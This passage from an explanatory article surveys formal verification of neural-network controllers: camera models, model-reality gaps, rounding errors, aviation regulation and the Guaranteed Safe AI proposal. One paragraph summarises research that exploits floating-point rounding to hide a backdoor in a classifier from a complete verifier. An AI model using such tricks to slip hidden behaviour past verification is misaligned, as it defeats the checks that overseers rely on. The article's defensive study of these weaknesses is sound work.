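This model needs no training images, but it produces only black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels and cannot represent noise. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the controller is safe, but their evidence about landing is less convincing than their camera model. The specification concerns a single unsafe region, the horizon is 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, and the paper gives network-verification times for at most 600 of the 4,096 regions of the state space.

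*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) bounds how much each pixel can change when objects in the scene move, then passes those bounds through the controller and the system's dynamics.

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) uses geometry to train a network that estimates the camera's position and orientation relative to a flat object of known shape, such as a traffic sign. The method gives a guaranteed limit on the estimation error, and the estimates stayed within it on images from a real event camera, which records changes in brightness. A closed-loop proof could then treat the error as bounded sensor noise and leave out the image. The guarantee requires the whole sign to be visible and the real image to differ from the calculated one in no more than a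 set number of pixels, and someone still has to show that the camera meets these conditions on the road.

### How a correct proof can miss the real system

A model can get the physics wrong as well as omit sensor behaviour such as reflections. Ivanov and colleagues assume that the car does not slip sideways, which is reasonable at 2.4 metres per second but not at racing speed. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) studied a neural highway-driving controller in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* and found that the written specification was inconsistent with the simulator supplied with it. Their proof of collision freedom has no time limit and allows reaction time and braking force to vary. When they tried to reconcile the simulator with the specification, they found numerous counterexamples, which they attribute to problems in the training environment.

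Delay can make a true claim false even if the network doesn't change. The small loop from the first section never goes below zero, so it satisfies "always x ≥ −0.5". Suppose its controller receives each state two steps late, and the state was 2 for some time before the start. The next states are then 1, 0 and −1, and the last of these violates the claim. With a delay of one step, the state reaches exactly −0.5, so the claim holds with no margin.

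The real system may also start outside I. The ACAS Xu analysis assumes the intruder approaches from more than 60,760 feet away, so it doesn't cover an intruder the sensors first detect at half that distance. A specification can omit a hazard, too. For example, a car that brakes hard for no reason satisfies "stop before the obstacle" even if the car behind hits it.

The usual way to account for the difference between model and reality is to add a disturbance large enough to cover it. This makes a proof harder to find and can also make the claim false. If the racing car's model allowed five missing rays, the claim would be false for the controllers that crashed in simulation. The engineers would then need a better controller, because no verifier can prove a false claim.

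Conformance testing helps engineers choose the size of the disturbance in the model. In *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata* (2016), Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues check whether recorded behaviour of the real system stays inside the model's reachable sets. If it doesn't, engineers can enlarge the disturbance until it does. This test would have exposed the reflections if someone had recorded runs in the unmodified hallway. It cannot expose conditions absent from the recordings, so even with an exact proof about the model, the evidence that the model covers the real system is statistical.

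### When the computer's arithmetic differs from the proof's

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round those numbers. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁷ + 1) − 10¹⁷ equals 0, because the nearest number the format can represent to 10¹⁷ + 1 is 10¹⁷. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1. The same network can therefore return different outputs on two processors that add numbers in different orders.

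Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues exploited rounding error in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021). They added neurons with very large and very small weights to an image classifier, creating a backdoor that changes its answer. MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory, did not detect the backdoor because its solver's rounding hid the effect. Jia and Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), showed that rounding can also make a verifier wrong about an ordinary trained network. They adjusted the brightness of images until a verifier only just declared them robust, then found misclassified images inside the supposedly safe region.

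Both examples concern classifiers, and the errors appear only near a decision boundary. A controller that picks one of several advisories has such boundaries too, so a tiny difference in two scores can change which way an aircraft turns.

One remedy is to round every computed bound outward, so that the true value stays inside. Another is to have the verifier write out a proof that a small separate program checks, as Isac, Barrett and colleagues do in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). If the checker uses exact arithmetic, it catches rounding errors in the verifier. The proof is still about a network that computes with real numbers, so it must also bound the rounding errors of the software that runs on the aircraft.

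Bak and Tran note that their method avoids these problems because it only runs the networks. This holds for the networks if the test computer and the aircraft round in the same way. But the method also uses linear programming to compute the sets of aircraft positions, and Bak and Tran mention numerical issues at the edges of those sets.

### Transformers, diffusion models and robot foundation models

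Manganaris and colleagues point out that the complexity that makes learned robot controllers useful around people also makes them hard to trust. The camera studies show how quickly verification becomes computationally demanding. Akinwande and colleagues tested three networks that estimate the distance to the obstacle from a colour image. Two of them use attention, the central operation in transformers, which weighs parts of the input against each other.

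| Distance-estimating network | Parameters | Cells proved in about 10 GPU-hours | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Original size, with attention | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

Verifying the most accurate network took about an hour per cell, and the full problem has 10,000 cells. The main obstacle is that verifiers have only loose bounds for attention. The network that is easiest to verify has more than twice the error of the most accurate one.

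Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, are far larger. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 4,000 times as many as the largest network in the table. This size makes a proof harder, and the specification would also need a precise set of permitted instructions and a model of every scene the robot might enter. Diffusion controllers produce an action by repeatedly removing noise from a random starting point. With ten rounds per action, a proof over 50 actions has to cover 500 passes through the network and account for the random numbers.

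Bak and Tran's rounding method works with any type of layer, but it doesn't help here because it depends on having few inputs. Even a black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible values. Current methods therefore seem unable to produce a full closed-loop proof for a vision-language-action model. The Simplex architecture is more realistic for now because it needs a proof only for its backup controller.

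### What aviation regulators say

Aviation authorities accept formal methods for conventional software. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for airborne software, describes how a proof can replace some tests. Neural networks fit the main standard badly because it requires engineers to trace each piece of code to a requirement, which nobody can do for an individual weight.

*Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, examines the use of formal methods on a network that predicts how long a mechanical part will last. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning treats formal methods as one optional way to show that a trained model is stable and robust. These properties are mostly open-loop, so meeting them would not show that an aircraft avoids collisions. In November 2025, EASA proposed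 more detailed rules on trustworthy AI for consultation.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) recommends starting with low-risk uses. It also distinguishes networks that are fixed after training from those that keep learning in operation. A proof that assumes fixed weights can apply only to the first kind.

### A world model for advanced AI

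*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof to much more capable AI systems. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. These correspond to f, φ and the proof method in the first section. The co-authors include Abate and Barrett, whose verification methods appear in earlier sections.

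The proposal allows a proof that establishes only an upper limit on the probability of harm, and a world model that includes uncertainty about its own accuracy. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help write the models and find the proofs, which people or simpler programs can then check. This is plausible for proofs, which are usually much easier to check than to find, but less convincing for world models, because no program can confirm that a model includes every relevant part of the world.

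Dickson (2024) makes this objection at length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to physical things, that the most serious threats involve systems too complex to model, such as human biology, and that nobody could measure the initial conditions of such systems in enough detail. Another objection is that some requirements are hard to specify. For example, "do no serious harm" is harder to write as a formula than "stay 500 feet apart".

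Supporters reply that a world model needs only enough detail to rule out the harm in question, and that it can be deliberately conservative, as an over-approximation is. They say engineers can begin with narrow tasks that have good models, such as running a power grid, and monitor the system for signs that the model is wrong. They also argue that testing alone gives no comparable guarantee for a system that may behave differently once it is in use.

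The reply is strong for narrow tasks but weak for a general assistant that can talk to anyone about anything, because a pessimistic model of human reactions would rule out almost every action. In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed to develop the approach. The braking study shows how far the approach still has to go. Its world model contains one car, one obstacle and a small image, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects even this model to the camera it replaces.
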